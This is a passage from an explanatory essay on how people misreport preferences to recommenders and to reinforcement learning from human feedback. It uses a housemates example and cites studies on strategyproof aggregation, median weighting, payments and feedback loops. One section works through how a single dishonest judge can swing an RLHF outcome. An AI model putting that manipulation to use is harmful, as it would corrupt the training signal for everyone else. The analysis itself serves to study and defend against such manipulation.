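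Most of this was probably an attempt to help the algorithm, which is closer to what the person making paperclips was doing than to what Ben was doing. It is still a problem for inference, because an observer who used likes to measure strength of feeling would conclude that the first group cared much more about music than the second, when the two groups had only received different instructions.

Participants in the experiment had no reason to compete. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked about something closer to the housemates' situation. Of the 100 users they surveyed, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but the practice evidently exists. Some users organise campaigns to promote writers they believe the algorithm suppresses.

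Such campaigns can improve the collective outcome even though the behaviour is dishonest. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, a recommender with limited data learns the tastes of the majority and misses those of a minority. If enough people in the majority pretend to like something the minority wants, the recommender starts offering it to the minority, and this can happen without making anyone worse off. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche ones to their records. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, with very little change in overall accuracy. But anyone who used those records to infer the campaigners' own tastes would be wrong.

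### What honest feedback costs

Developers who train language models on human judgements face the same incentives. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two judges and two features. The first judge cares only about the first feature and the second judge only about the second:

| | First feature | Second feature | Sum, honest judges | Sum, if the first judge lies |
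|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Answer B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

In the last column, the first judge pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first. This cancels the other judge's preference, and the system switches from A to B. The first judge's value rises from ½ to ¾, and the other judge's falls from ½ to 0.

This example uses a method from Zhong and colleagues, who state that they assume non-strategic feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without this assumption, a single dishonest judge can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. She can do this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including her, but that happens to come with an answer she slightly prefers.

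A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to show how much total value this requirement can sacrifice. Suppose each of k judges has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that judge and almost nothing to the rest, and all of them value one further answer at nearly 1. The shared answer has a total value of nearly k. A strategyproof procedure that follows one judge picks that judge's favourite, with a total of about 1. One that always chooses between the same two answers may have to pick an answer nobody wants. In the worst case, a strategyproof procedure achieves only 1/k of the best possible total, however much data it has.

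The housemates face a milder version of this drawback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strategyproof procedure in effect offers each person a menu that only other people's reports can change, and gives her what she likes best on it. One such procedure picks a person at random and follows their preferences. For Ann and Ben, this means tossing a coin between quiet and a full party, although both would rather have guests until ten than take that chance.

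Another strategyproof procedure takes a separate vote on each question and counts only which option each person prefers. Ben then gains nothing from hosting sixteen extra parties, because 73 evenings with guests and 89 both count as one vote for guests. But the housemates' vote is tied again.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each judge's weights and takes the median for each feature, because a judge who is above the median can't move it by claiming an even higher weight. The method then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. Judges can gain a little from lying because the estimates are noisy, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. With enough judges and data, the policy approaches the best one.

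This result needs two strong assumptions, that policies can vary each feature independently and that the median weight is close to the average. Suppose nine housemates slightly prefer quiet, by 0.1 each, and the tenth prefers guests by 5. The sum favours guests, but the median favours quiet. Using the median protects the group if the tenth housemate is exaggerating, but it also disregards the strength of his preference if he is sincere.

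Payments can discourage people from misreporting their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training schemes based on an older idea from auctions, in which each person pays for the loss that their report imposes on others. Suppose quiet is worth £2 more than guests to Ann, and guests are worth £1 more than quiet to Ben. If Ben claims £3, the guests come, but he owes £2 for something worth £1 to him, so he does better by telling the truth. Like any scheme that measures preferences in money, however, this favours the rich.

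Another option is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that with the right rule for adjusting the weights, workers who want lasting influence do best by being truthful. The average loss from not knowing in advance who is most accurate also shrinks towards zero, which it doesn't under a median rule. But their workers answer questions such as whether a road is congested, which can later be checked against sensors in the road, and a mediator has no similar way to check how much Ben likes company.

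### Records from before anyone knew

The housemates' original logs seem free of strategic behaviour, because Ann and Ben didn't know at the time that anyone would use them to settle a dispute. Fickinger and colleagues make a similar point about Tay, which might have learned to respond more politely from conversations among people who weren't talking to it. A record made this way removes the motive to influence that particular decision.

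Even years of clicks that nobody collected for research may partly reflect people's attempts to influence a recommender. In the music experiment, one group received no information about the algorithm and was told to behave as on Spotify or a similar service. These people gave three more likes and dislikes, on average, than those who had been told that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues infer that they were already acting on their own beliefs about how such algorithms learn. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users shape their recommendations, warns that an algorithm may misinterpret such behaviour and become less accurate.

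An old record also helps only with the mediator's first decision, because after that Ben knows that his evenings count. If the mediator plans to update the estimates, Ben's next hundred evenings are both evidence about his taste and a way to influence the next decision. Frequent updates reduce what he can gain from each exaggeration, because each estimate then applies to fewer evenings. But if he loses 8 units by exaggerating for a hundred evenings, he would still gain overall even if the estimate applied only to the following month. The mediator could promise never to update the estimates, but would then miss any real change in what Ben wants.

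Updating can go wrong even if nobody is trying to influence anything, because the system's earlier actions affect the behaviour it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from this, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. The same could happen with the housemates. After a month of quiet evenings that the mediator arranged, Ben may have lost touch with some friends and invite fewer people when he is next alone. An observer who fits a new reward function to those evenings will conclude that he never liked company as much as the first log suggested.
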